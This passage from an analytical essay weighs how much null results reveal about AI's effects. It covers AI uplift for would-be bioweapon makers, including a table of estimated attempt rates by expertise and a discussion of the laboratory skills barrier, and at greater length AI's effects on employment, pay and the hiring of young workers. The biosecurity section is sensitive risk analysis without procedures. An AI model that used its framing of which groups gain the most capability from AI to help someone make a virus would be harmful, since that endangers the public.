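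| | Biology PhDs with lab training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus, at present | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able to make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million able, at present | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million able, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
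| Attempts per 1,000 years, at present | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Attempts per 1,000 years, with AI | 18 | 132 | 40 |

PhDs are less than 0.1% of the people in the table, but at present they account for about half of the expected attempts. With AI, their share falls to less than a tenth. Experts already succeed fairly often, so AI can multiply their success rate by at most five, whereas the other groups start so low that their rates could rise tenfold or more. If these numbers are roughly right, experts are the greater danger until AI becomes good enough to help everyone else, and the largest increase comes from people with some scientific education.

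A null result among beginners should therefore barely change estimates of the danger from experts. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had the skills that Active Site's participants lacked. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists at the laboratory bench, and trials of their written plans have had mixed results. But Active Site's trial still tested a relevant group. Half of its participants were studying biological sciences and another third were in other technical fields, so many will soon belong to the middle column.

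### How high is the laboratory barrier?

The best reason to take the null result seriously is that fewer beginners finished with AI than people had predicted. If 27% of beginners could finish with AI, a group of 77 would produce four finishers or fewer about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would happen about four times in a thousand. The trial was too small to measure how much AI helps, but it was large enough to show that few beginners could finish in eight weeks with the AI available that summer. The 95% interval for their success rate has an upper limit of about 13%.

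Practical obstacles also give reason to expect that better advice won't be enough. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, which reading can't replace. Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that lack of skill is often a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge for an untrained person. A procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another until someone adjusts it to the local equipment and ingredients. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid the police. However well AI helps with planning, the chance of a successful attack can't exceed the chance of success at its hardest step.

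In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak dispute how difficult the laboratory work is. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of practice, and they accept that this kind of expert judgment is a real barrier. But they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, which US universities teach to more than 100,000 biology graduates a year and which some teenagers have learned at home.

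The trial partly supports them. Of the participants who had only the internet, 55% managed to keep human cells alive, a skill that was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks, so learning one skill did not usually lead to success at the whole sequence.

This could mean that the later tasks require expert judgment, or only that eight weeks was too short. Eight weeks is near the low end of the time Jia and colleagues think a beginner needs to learn a complete procedure, and a determined attacker could take a year. A longer trial could show which explanation is right, even without an AI group. If many more beginners finished after six months, inexperience would be only a temporary obstacle, and the low success rates of 2025 would be much less reassuring.

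## What do employment totals show, and how large a loss would they reveal?

Active Site's trial had 153 participants. Studies of job losses can use surveys and official records that cover far more people, so chance affects their results less, but they have no control group. A team at Yale tracks the mix of occupations, two economists at the AI company Anthropic compare unemployment in jobs exposed and unexposed to AI, and a Danish study follows the pay of people who use chatbots. All three report null results, but each would have missed different losses.

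### The mix of occupations

Martha Gimbel's team at Yale's Budget Lab measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing with a dissimilarity index. For each occupation, the researchers take the difference between its share of all workers at a starting date and its share now. They add up the differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and divide by two, because a worker who changes occupation lowers one share and raises another. The result is the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Here is an invented workforce of 100 people:

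| | At the start | If three office workers change occupation | If every occupation loses a tenth of its jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Care workers | 30 | 32 | 27 |
| Builders | 30 | 31 | 27 |
| Dissimilarity index | | 3% | 0% |

The index measures only changes in job shares, so it stays at zero when a tenth of all jobs disappear evenly. Detecting that loss requires looking at total employment separately.

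The team's first report, in October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The researchers also found no sign that unemployed people increasingly came from exposed occupations. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix still did not clearly follow AI's arrival.

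About 160 million Americans have jobs, so one point on the index represents 1.6 million workers. If AI pushed 400,000 office workers into other occupations, the index would move by about a quarter of a point. That would be hard to distinguish from movements caused by the many other reasons occupations grow and shrink. The shares also come from a household survey, so they contain random errors. These errors add up instead of canceling out because the index sums the sizes of the changes regardless of their direction.

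AI could even make the index fall. Suppose that without AI, office workers would have grown from 40% to 42% of the workforce, and that AI stopped this growth. The index would then be zero instead of 2%, despite the harm. The steady share of workers in highly exposed occupations could hide a loss in the same way, since white-collar employment normally grows.

Friedman, a Substack commentator, thinks the main problem is that official job categories can't capture how AI is changing work. He is right about changes within a job, such as an accountant who now spends the day checking a chatbot's figures. But his objection is weaker for mass displacement, because an accountant who loses the job and becomes a care worker changes the recorded mix of occupations.

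### Unemployment in the most exposed jobs

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) look directly for people who have lost work. They first score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI is actually doing. A task counts if a language model could at least double its speed and people often use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for it at work. Tasks that Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks it helps a person do get half. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, score zero.

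Massenkoff and McCrory use the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with an exposure score of zero. Since ChatGPT's release, the gap between the two groups has changed by a small and statistically insignificant amount. They estimate from their confidence interval that they could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate relative to the other group's.

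The US labor force is about 170 million people, so a quarter of it is 42.5 million. A 1-point rise in that group's unemployment rate would put about 425,000 more people out of work but raise the national rate by only a quarter of a point. If an occupation with 400,000 workers vanished and all of them were looking for work, the comparison might still show no significant difference.

If the confidence interval extends 1 point on either side of the estimate, even a true 1-point rise in unemployment would be statistically significant only about half the time. The next table uses that interval and starts from Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment rates of 3% for the exposed group and 4% for the country.

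| Unemployment in the most exposed quarter | Extra people out of work | National rate | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 210,000 | 4.1% | 16% |
| 4% | 425,000 | 4.25% | 50% |
| 4.4% | 600,000 | 4.4% | 80% |
| 6% | 1.3 million | 4.75% | Over 99% |
| 43% | 16 million | 13% to 14% | Over 99% |

The last two rows are Massenkoff and McCrory's own scenarios. The 6% rate represents a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", since unemployment doubled in the recession of 2007–09. The rate would reach 43% if the most exposed tenth of all workers lost their jobs, because that tenth makes up two-fifths of the exposed quarter. The study is good evidence that neither had happened by early 2026, though the second would have been obvious without a study.

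The confidence interval does not account for differences between the two groups, which weaken the comparison. The exposed workers earn 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them have a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. The two groups therefore react differently to economic shocks. During the pandemic, unemployment rose far more among the unexposed, who mostly work in person. Similarly, if restaurants had a bad year, rising unemployment among their workers could hide job losses among programmers.

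Massenkoff and McCrory varied the cutoff for the exposed group from the top half of workers to the top 5%, and also tried records of unemployment insurance claims. They found no clear harm in any version. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one arbitrary choice, but none of these checks fully removes the problem of comparing different occupations.

The exposure scores add uncertainty because they are based on how people use one company's chatbot. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, warn that measures based on chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. If such errors halve the measured difference, a true difference of 2 points, or 850,000 people, would appear as 1 point.

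Massenkoff and McCrory also work for Anthropic, which sells the technology they are studying, and a finding of little unemployment is convenient for the company. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly predicted severe job losses, so their result does not simply repeat the company's position. The unemployment figures come from a public survey and the exposure scores are public too, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

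### The pay of people who use chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers whether they use AI, instead of using exposure scores. They surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces replied in late 2024. The researchers matched the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024.

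Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay since November 2022 and found no effect of chatbot use on earnings. They rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or who said they saved over an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use did earn about 9% more than otherwise similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

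This null is precise mainly because the sample is large. Pay changes among similar workers had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. A simple comparison of 25,000 people, split evenly between users and non-users, would therefore have a standard error of about 0.4 points, compared with almost 5 points for 153 people. The study's intervals are wider than this simple comparison implies, partly because colleagues' pay tends to move together.

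The method did detect some changes. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, a sign that more of them had recently changed occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few users switched to affect the average.

On a salary of $60,000, 2% is $1,200 a year. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the 2025 version of the study, put average time savings at 3%, so pay would have risen by only about 3% even if employers had passed on the whole gain. The 2% bound therefore rules out full sharing of the gains, though not by much. The 2025 version also gave a tighter bound of 1%, but the newer 2% figure is the one to cite.

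Even the 2% limit may be too tight for an effect that builds up slowly. Users' pay was already rising slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the calculation behind the limit subtracts a separate trend for users. This is sensible, but it can also remove part of a gradual effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this for job switching, where the adjustment lowers the estimate from about 4% to 1.3%. Their month-by-month estimates do not subtract the trend, and they rule out changes in earnings larger than 3%.

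An average can also hide losses. If one user in 20 lost a fifth of their pay and nobody else's pay changed, average pay would fall by just 1%.

### Who is missing from the Danish records?

Everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations when the researchers drew the sample in June 2024. A translator or journalist who had lost work by then and found nothing else could not take part. So the study's precise result about pay describes people who kept or found a job.

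A second analysis partly fills the gap by comparing workplaces, using the records of all their employees, including those who had since left. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people or lose more of them than other workplaces, either overall or among workers early in their careers. Danish employment of young people in exposed occupations did fall, but it fell no more at firms that had adopted AI than at other firms. This is evidence against the idea that firms were replacing young staff with chatbots in 2023 and 2024.

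Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't gives weaker evidence about people who were never hired. Employers that expected AI to do the work soon might have held back on hiring whether or not they already used it, and Humlum and Vestergaard note that the comparison would then understate the effect. More generally, such a comparison can't reveal a change that affects both groups, a problem they call the "missing intercept".

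They give several reasons to think this missing part is small. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of the country's hours and earnings. In their economic model, chatbots affect non-users mainly through their effects on users, which had been small. Almost all non-users also said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. The steady 20% is the best of these arguments, although it assumes that the share would not have grown without chatbots. The survey answers are weak evidence, because few people know what they would have earned without AI.

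The study also covers only the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which mostly answered questions and drafted text, so it cannot show what happens when AI agents carry out whole projects.

### How deeply has AI entered the workplace?

A null result is less reassuring if few people have used the technology intensively. Bick and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans which tasks they use AI for, and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of their work, at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. Among individual tasks, over 40% reach the one-fifth threshold and under 3% reach one-half.

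When only some workers in an occupation use AI, job losses among them have a smaller effect on the occupation's unemployment rate. If a third of customer service agents use AI and 3% of those users lose their jobs because of it, unemployment in the occupation rises by only 1 percentage point. But non-users can also be harmed, because an employer may keep an agent who is good with AI and dismiss a colleague who has never used it. Adoption surveys measure how widely AI is used, so they can't identify who has been harmed by it.

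Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have published differing findings on AI and employment. According to CFO Dive, Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan reported in August 2025 "a striking correlation" between AI's prevalence in an occupation and the rise in its unemployment since 2022, and suggested that displacement might be starting. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared industries in Europe and the US. They found that productivity had grown faster where more people used AI, but found no clear evidence of a link between AI use and employment.

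Both results can be accurate, because an industry can dismiss programmers and hire salespeople without changing its total employment. The correlation across occupations is strongest in technology, so it could reflect AI, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, or both.

In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, most firms surveyed in and around Arkansas and Missouri expected AI to cause little or no change in their staffing over the next year. Firms used AI to increase output with their existing staff. That is good for those employees, but without AI some of these firms might have hired more people to meet the same demand.

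### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs takes a more direct approach by counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. It counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The pace has risen. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the April 2026 count, about 21,900, was the highest for any month up to then.

This count is compatible with the null results. If all 208,000 people came from the most exposed quarter of workers and were still looking for a job, unemployment in that group would be about half a percentage point higher, which is half the smallest increase Massenkoff and McCrory say they could detect. But most have probably found other work. The count averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. If each person took four months to find a job, about 20,000 would be unemployed at any time, or roughly one in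 8,500 members of the labor force.

The detection limit is more worrying when stated as the number of workers displaced each year. If each job search lasts four months, AI would have to displace more than 100,000 people from exposed jobs every month, or about 1.3 million a year, to keep 425,000 extra people unemployed. The unemployment comparison would have only an even chance of detecting a loss of that size.

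Employers' explanations for their staffing decisions are unreliable because they can overstate or understate AI's role. A chief executive may tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient rather than admit to over-hiring or weak sales. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* describes the payments company Block's 40% staff cut as AI-related, but outsiders could not tell how many of those jobs AI could do. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because it angers staff and customers.

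The count misses many losses. A publisher that stops sending work to freelance translators lays nobody off. A small firm makes no public announcement, and a company that loses its customers to a chatbot may simply blame falling demand. The 208,000 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the jobs lost to AI. Its growth is also hard to interpret, because companies may have become more willing to give AI as a reason.

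Researchers can use companies' explanations for job cuts to decide where to look for effects of AI. Goldman bankers surveyed in 2025 reported that 11% of their client companies were cutting jobs because of AI, compared with 31% in technology, media and communications (Fortune, 2025). Researchers can then check what companies say against what they do. Goldman's Ronnie Walker found that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply in 2025, although he found no relationship between AI exposure and job losses across the whole economy, according to Fortune. The sharper cuts give the companies' explanations some support but don't confirm them, because a company that was already planning cuts has more reason to talk about AI.

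### How jobs can disappear while unemployment stays flat

The official unemployment rate counts only people who have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. How job losses affect the rate therefore depends on what people do afterward. This table uses the example of 400,000 people losing their jobs in a labor force of 170 million.

| What happens next | Unemployed | Labor force | Unemployment rate |
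|---|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | 6.8 million | 170 million | 4.00% |
| All 400,000 look for work | 7.2 million | 170 million | 4.24% |
| All 400,000 stop looking | 6.8 million | 169.6 million | 4.01% |
| All 400,000 take worse jobs that employers could not fill | 6.8 million | 170 million | 4.00% |
| All 400,000 look for work, while 300,000 other unemployed people get jobs building data centers | 6.9 million | 170 million | 4.06% |

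Fairlie and Wu's wider count, which includes graduates who want a job but are not looking for one, adds nearly 2 percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate. Hidden unemployment is therefore common among graduates, but it does not seem to be growing much, since the wider rate did not rise significantly either. The wider count would still miss someone who stayed at university and did not yet want a job.

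People who move to other work can lose income, and only pay records show that loss. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei found that workers displaced from jobs disrupted by technology take about a month longer to find a new one, lose more than 3% of their real earnings, and tend to end up in more routine jobs, IBTimes UK reports. As soon as they start the new job, they count as employed in the unemployment rate, just like people who never lost anything.

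New entrants to the job market are even harder to detect. Massenkoff and McCrory group unemployed people by their previous job, so someone who has never had a job is in neither the exposed nor the unexposed group. For this reason, they also measured how often young people start jobs in exposed occupations, and found a 14% fall that was barely statistically significant.

AI also creates demand for labor. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction jobs exposed to the data center boom had grown by 216,000 since 2022, and a later Goldman estimate puts the gain at 319,000 above trend, which is more than all the layoffs in Goldman's count. But a 50-year-old copywriter in Boston is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas. The layoff count and the construction estimate are also not directly comparable, because the first includes every announced loss and the second is a net gain.

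Much of this demand may also be temporary. Fortune cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, that the boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent ones. If construction stops, total employment could fall that year even if AI displaces no more workers.

The construction boom lowers national unemployment, which helps to hide job losses in offices. But it also widens the unemployment gap between workers who are exposed to AI and those who aren't, because builders and electricians have little exposure. That would make AI's harm to office workers look larger in a study that compares the two groups, like Massenkoff and McCrory's. Their null result is therefore somewhat more convincing than the flat national rate, because the boom should have made a difference easier to find.

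### Which losses remain possible?

The null results count heavily against the claim that mass displacement has already happened. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. So far, employment looks much more like Acemoglu's forecast than like the early end of Amodei's. But Amodei's period runs until 2030, so data from 2026 can't yet show that his forecast is wrong.

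The Burning Glass Institute counts 1.5 million white-collar jobs as missing. If that had left 1.5 million exposed workers unemployed, the unemployment rate in the most exposed quarter of workers would be about 3.5 percentage points higher, an increase Massenkoff and McCrory could hardly have overlooked. So either the jobs would not have existed even without AI, or the people who would have filled them are working elsewhere, studying or no longer looking for work.

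People could still be moving steadily into worse jobs, even at a rate of a million a year. A few occupations could have nearly disappeared, or newer models could have brought rapid change that the Danish records end too early to capture. The Yale update of October 2026 makes a sudden collapse in the preceding months unlikely, but it would not have revealed a loss of a few hundred thousand jobs.

Slower hiring is the possibility with the most evidence. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI.

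## Can a stable total hide losses in one group?

If employers are responding to AI by hiring less, most of the harm falls on people looking for their first job. They are a small part of the workforce, so they can lose many jobs without much effect on the total, just as a trial's average can hide the rare user whom AI helps enormously. The arithmetic is simple:

change in total = group's share × group's change + everyone else's share × everyone else's change

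Suppose a group holds 3% of all jobs and loses 15% of its own. If nothing else changes, total employment falls by only 0.45%. In the United States, with about 160 million jobs, that is a loss of 720,000. Employment among everyone else has to grow by 0.46% to offset it, which is less than a normal year's growth.

Economists worry most about young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their payroll study in August 2026, with data through June. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of their sample, and in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 57% of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Young workers in exposed jobs are therefore at most about 5.7% of the sample. A 15% fall in their employment would lower total employment in the sample by no more than 0.9%. The actual fall was about 11%, which lowers the total by at most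 0.6%.

| Workers in the payroll sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Everyone aged 22–25 | −2% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages and occupations | +6% |

There was a 2% dip among young workers as a whole and growth among highly exposed workers as a whole. The loss is obvious only among workers who were both young and highly exposed.

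### The payroll study

The data come from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appeared in the records continuously from January 2021. They found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in other occupations (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

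Employers created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The losses were larger in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, but young workers' employment did not follow that pattern where people mostly use it as an assistant. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

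ADP Research reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell 3% in the year to July 2026, while their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment fell 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose 1.8% in the least exposed, so the gap was slightly wider in the older group. One possible reason is that people who were not hired at 24 are now missing from the workforce at 27.

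### What changed from the 2025 version

Young people in exposed jobs might work for companies that have had a few bad years. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same company, so that a company-wide hiring freeze affects both sides of the comparison. This method produced the headline figures in 2025, a relative decline of 13% in the August version and 16% in November. The 2026 revision leads with the 19% gap from a simpler measure. That gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, but 13%, 16% and 19% don't form one series because the first two figures come from the within-company method.

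The within-firm result is weaker in the revision. The researchers improved how they match jobs to exposure scores and filled in many missing occupations. With the new data and the original August 2025 rules for choosing firms, the decline for the most exposed fifth shrinks by more than half, to about 5%, and is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The decline for the second most exposed fifth is about 12% and still significant. With looser rules, which keep more firms, the declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are significant.

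The decline within firms is probably real, but its size depends on choices that outsiders would have trouble judging. If AI is the cause, it is also odd that the decline is larger in the second most exposed fifth than in the most exposed. Comparing occupations within a firm can also hide some harm. If a company loses customers to a chatbot and stops hiring altogether, the method attributes that to the firm rather than to AI.

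### Other explanations for the decline

The revision tests several rival explanations. The next table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison accounts for | Gap in growth, in percentage points | 95% interval |
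|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to 1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to 3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked.

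Over-hiring in technology doesn't explain much either. The gap is essentially unchanged without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms.

Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Accounting for it halves the gap, but it is unclear how to interpret this. If the pandemic damaged young people's education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case accounting for education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. Young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so education can't explain the whole gap. The last row of the table is itself a null result, and its interval includes both no gap and the original gap of 18 points.

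The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, and was up about 13 points by mid-2020. It was back to its old relative level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a temporary boom would have returned employment to its old level, not pushed it lower. This is reasonable, but employers who have over-hired can also cut too many jobs, and whatever was reducing employment before ChatGPT may have continued.

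Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal point out in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, that AI could do little in 2022. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024, when AI was a more plausible cause. Mahoney and colleagues think other factors may explain the earlier decline in hiring.

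### Does the rest of the country look the same?

The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the payroll records. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 2.2 points relative to the least exposed, with an interval from −5.5 to 1.1. The gap in the payroll records over the same period was 13.2 points.

The survey and the payroll records show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points respectively. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment rising 13% in the most exposed occupations and falling 12% in the least exposed. Part of this difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. But if the growth is real, young people who could not get office jobs in finance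 may have found them in hospitals and town halls. The losses in one sector would then be real even though the national loss was small.

Fairlie and Wu's null result for recent graduates is also compatible with fewer young people in exposed jobs. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now manages a restaurant is employed, though not in an exposed occupation. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI was already slowing hiring in 2024 and 2025, their baseline includes some of the harm. The SIEPR brief puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. About half of that increase matches the general rise in unemployment since 2022. Still, the null result makes it less likely that most of the young workers missing from exposed jobs were out of work and looking, because graduate unemployment should then have kept climbing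 noticeably.

The 14% fall in job starts that Massenkoff and McCrory found is more direct evidence of slower hiring. They measured how often 22- to 25-year-olds start a new job in an exposed occupation, which is possible because the government's monthly survey interviews the same people several times. Job starts in exposed and unexposed occupations moved together until 2024, when starts in exposed ones began to fall behind. The fall was barely significant, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to about 28%.

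A fall in job starts also doesn't show what happened to the people who were not hired. Some may have stayed in their existing jobs, and others may have gone into a different occupation. A person can also appear to have changed occupation because the survey mislabeled their job one month.

### Who gains and who loses when firms adopt AI

Comparing occupations doesn't show whether the firms that cut junior hiring are the ones that use AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (September 2026) studied this in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They count a company as an AI adopter if it advertises jobs that involve using generative AI. A company that adopts AI may already have been planning to change its staffing, so they compare its foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. The parent's decision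 to adopt AI is less likely to reflect a foreign affiliate's hiring plans than the parent's own.

They find that affiliates of AI-adopting companies end up with a smaller share of junior staff, mainly because they employ more senior people. For example, if an office has 40 junior and 60 senior employees and adds 10 senior ones, the junior share falls from 40% to about 36% although no junior job has disappeared. Total employment also shows signs of modest growth. Senior employment shifts towards exposed occupations, and junior employment may be shifting away from them, though the evidence for that is weaker.

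On this evidence, experienced workers gain, and juniors fall behind them without losing many jobs overall. That is better news than an 11% fall, but both results can be right, because the payroll figure covers only juniors in exposed occupations, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink's covers juniors of all kinds at affiliates of international companies.

Evidence from small Danish firms is more worrying. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, used official surveys to identify firms that first used AI in 2023. It estimated each firm's growth trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment later departed from that trend. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen about 11% further below trend than at similar firms that did not use AI. Adopters' employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below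 in others. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not have more people leave. These firms employ so few workers that the national total hardly changed.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no such drop in hiring at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but their records ended in 2024, and the gap in the central bank's data nearly doubled after that. The newer estimate is also weak because it bases its trend on two years of recovery from the pandemic. If adopters were growing unusually fast in those years, they would probably have fallen behind that trend even without AI.

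### How searching produces false alarms

A researcher who distrusts a stable total can divide it by age, sex, region and occupation until some group shows a loss. Suppose AI affects nobody, and the researcher tests 20 independent groups for a decline at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the researcher publishes only the group with the false alarm, readers will see a significant decline and have no idea that there were 19 other tests. (An ordinary two-sided test also produces false gains, so the chance of at least one false *decline* is about 40%.)

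The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. This makes real harms harder to detect. A study with 80% power to detect a loss in one group would have only about 41% power after the correction. Finding no significant losses after testing many groups and correcting for it is therefore less reassuring than the number of tests suggests.

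The payroll study's main comparison contains 24 estimates, for six age groups and four levels of exposure. If AI had no effect and nothing else differed between occupations, about one of the 24 would be significant by chance, but four are. Two are the declines for 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, another is a smaller decline among 26- to 30-year-olds, and the last is a gain among people in their forties. Only the two declines for the youngest workers remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, so chance is a poor explanation for them. The correction can't rule out the other explanations, because a real decline caused by changes in education would be just as likely to remain significant.

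Researchers can also avoid the problem by naming the group before they look at the data. With one group and one test, the chance of a false alarm is back to 5%. Massenkoff and McCrory's 14% figure deserves more weight than its p-value alone would suggest because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already drawn attention to workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations before it was published. A result that close to the threshold would be very weak evidence if it were one of 20 unplanned comparisons.

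Repeating the test in other data also helps rule out false alarms. If the researcher with 20 groups tests them all again in a second, independent dataset, an unharmed group has only a 0.25% chance of producing a false alarm both times. Counting only results that appear in both datasets cuts the chance of any false alarm among the 20 groups from 64% to about 5%. New months of data from the same firms are a weaker check. Still, the payroll gap widened after the researchers had named the group, whereas a chance gap would more likely have shrunk.

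In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, an economist describes doubting the payroll study at first. The economist's own research had found that employment was about 4% higher where an industry's AI exposure was one standard deviation higher, and the decline among young workers was not visible in aggregate data. The doubts eased after Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the résumés of 62 million workers at about 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI while senior employment grew. They used different data and a different method, so the same quirk of data or method is unlikely to explain both results. Both studies could still share a confounder, such as remote work making employers reluctant to train beginners.

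### When a loss in one group should count

A stable total can't rule out a small loss in one group, but it limits how large that loss can be, so any claimed loss has to be consistent with the total. For example, if AI had halved young people's employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and nothing else had changed, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample would be down about 28%. It is down 2%, and growth in other occupations offset only about 4 points.

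A loss that passes this check should take precedence over the total if researchers named the group in advance or found the loss again in independent data. The losses among young workers in exposed office jobs meet this standard, because the payroll records and the national survey show very similar results for professional services, information and finance. A 23-year-old looking for work in a bank can therefore face a worse job market even when overall employment figures are good. Attributing the losses to AI also requires evidence against the rival explanations. AI probably explains some of the decline since 2024, but the estimates that account for education are consistent with either a large effect or none.

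In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found no effect of AI on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with fewer jobs for young workers and little change in pay. The two studies cover different workers, so both could be right. But the result for service workers is one of several subgroup estimates from a single study. It is a good reason to test service workers' pay in other records, but not enough to conclude that AI has cut it.

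## Did AI change election results, and could anyone tell?

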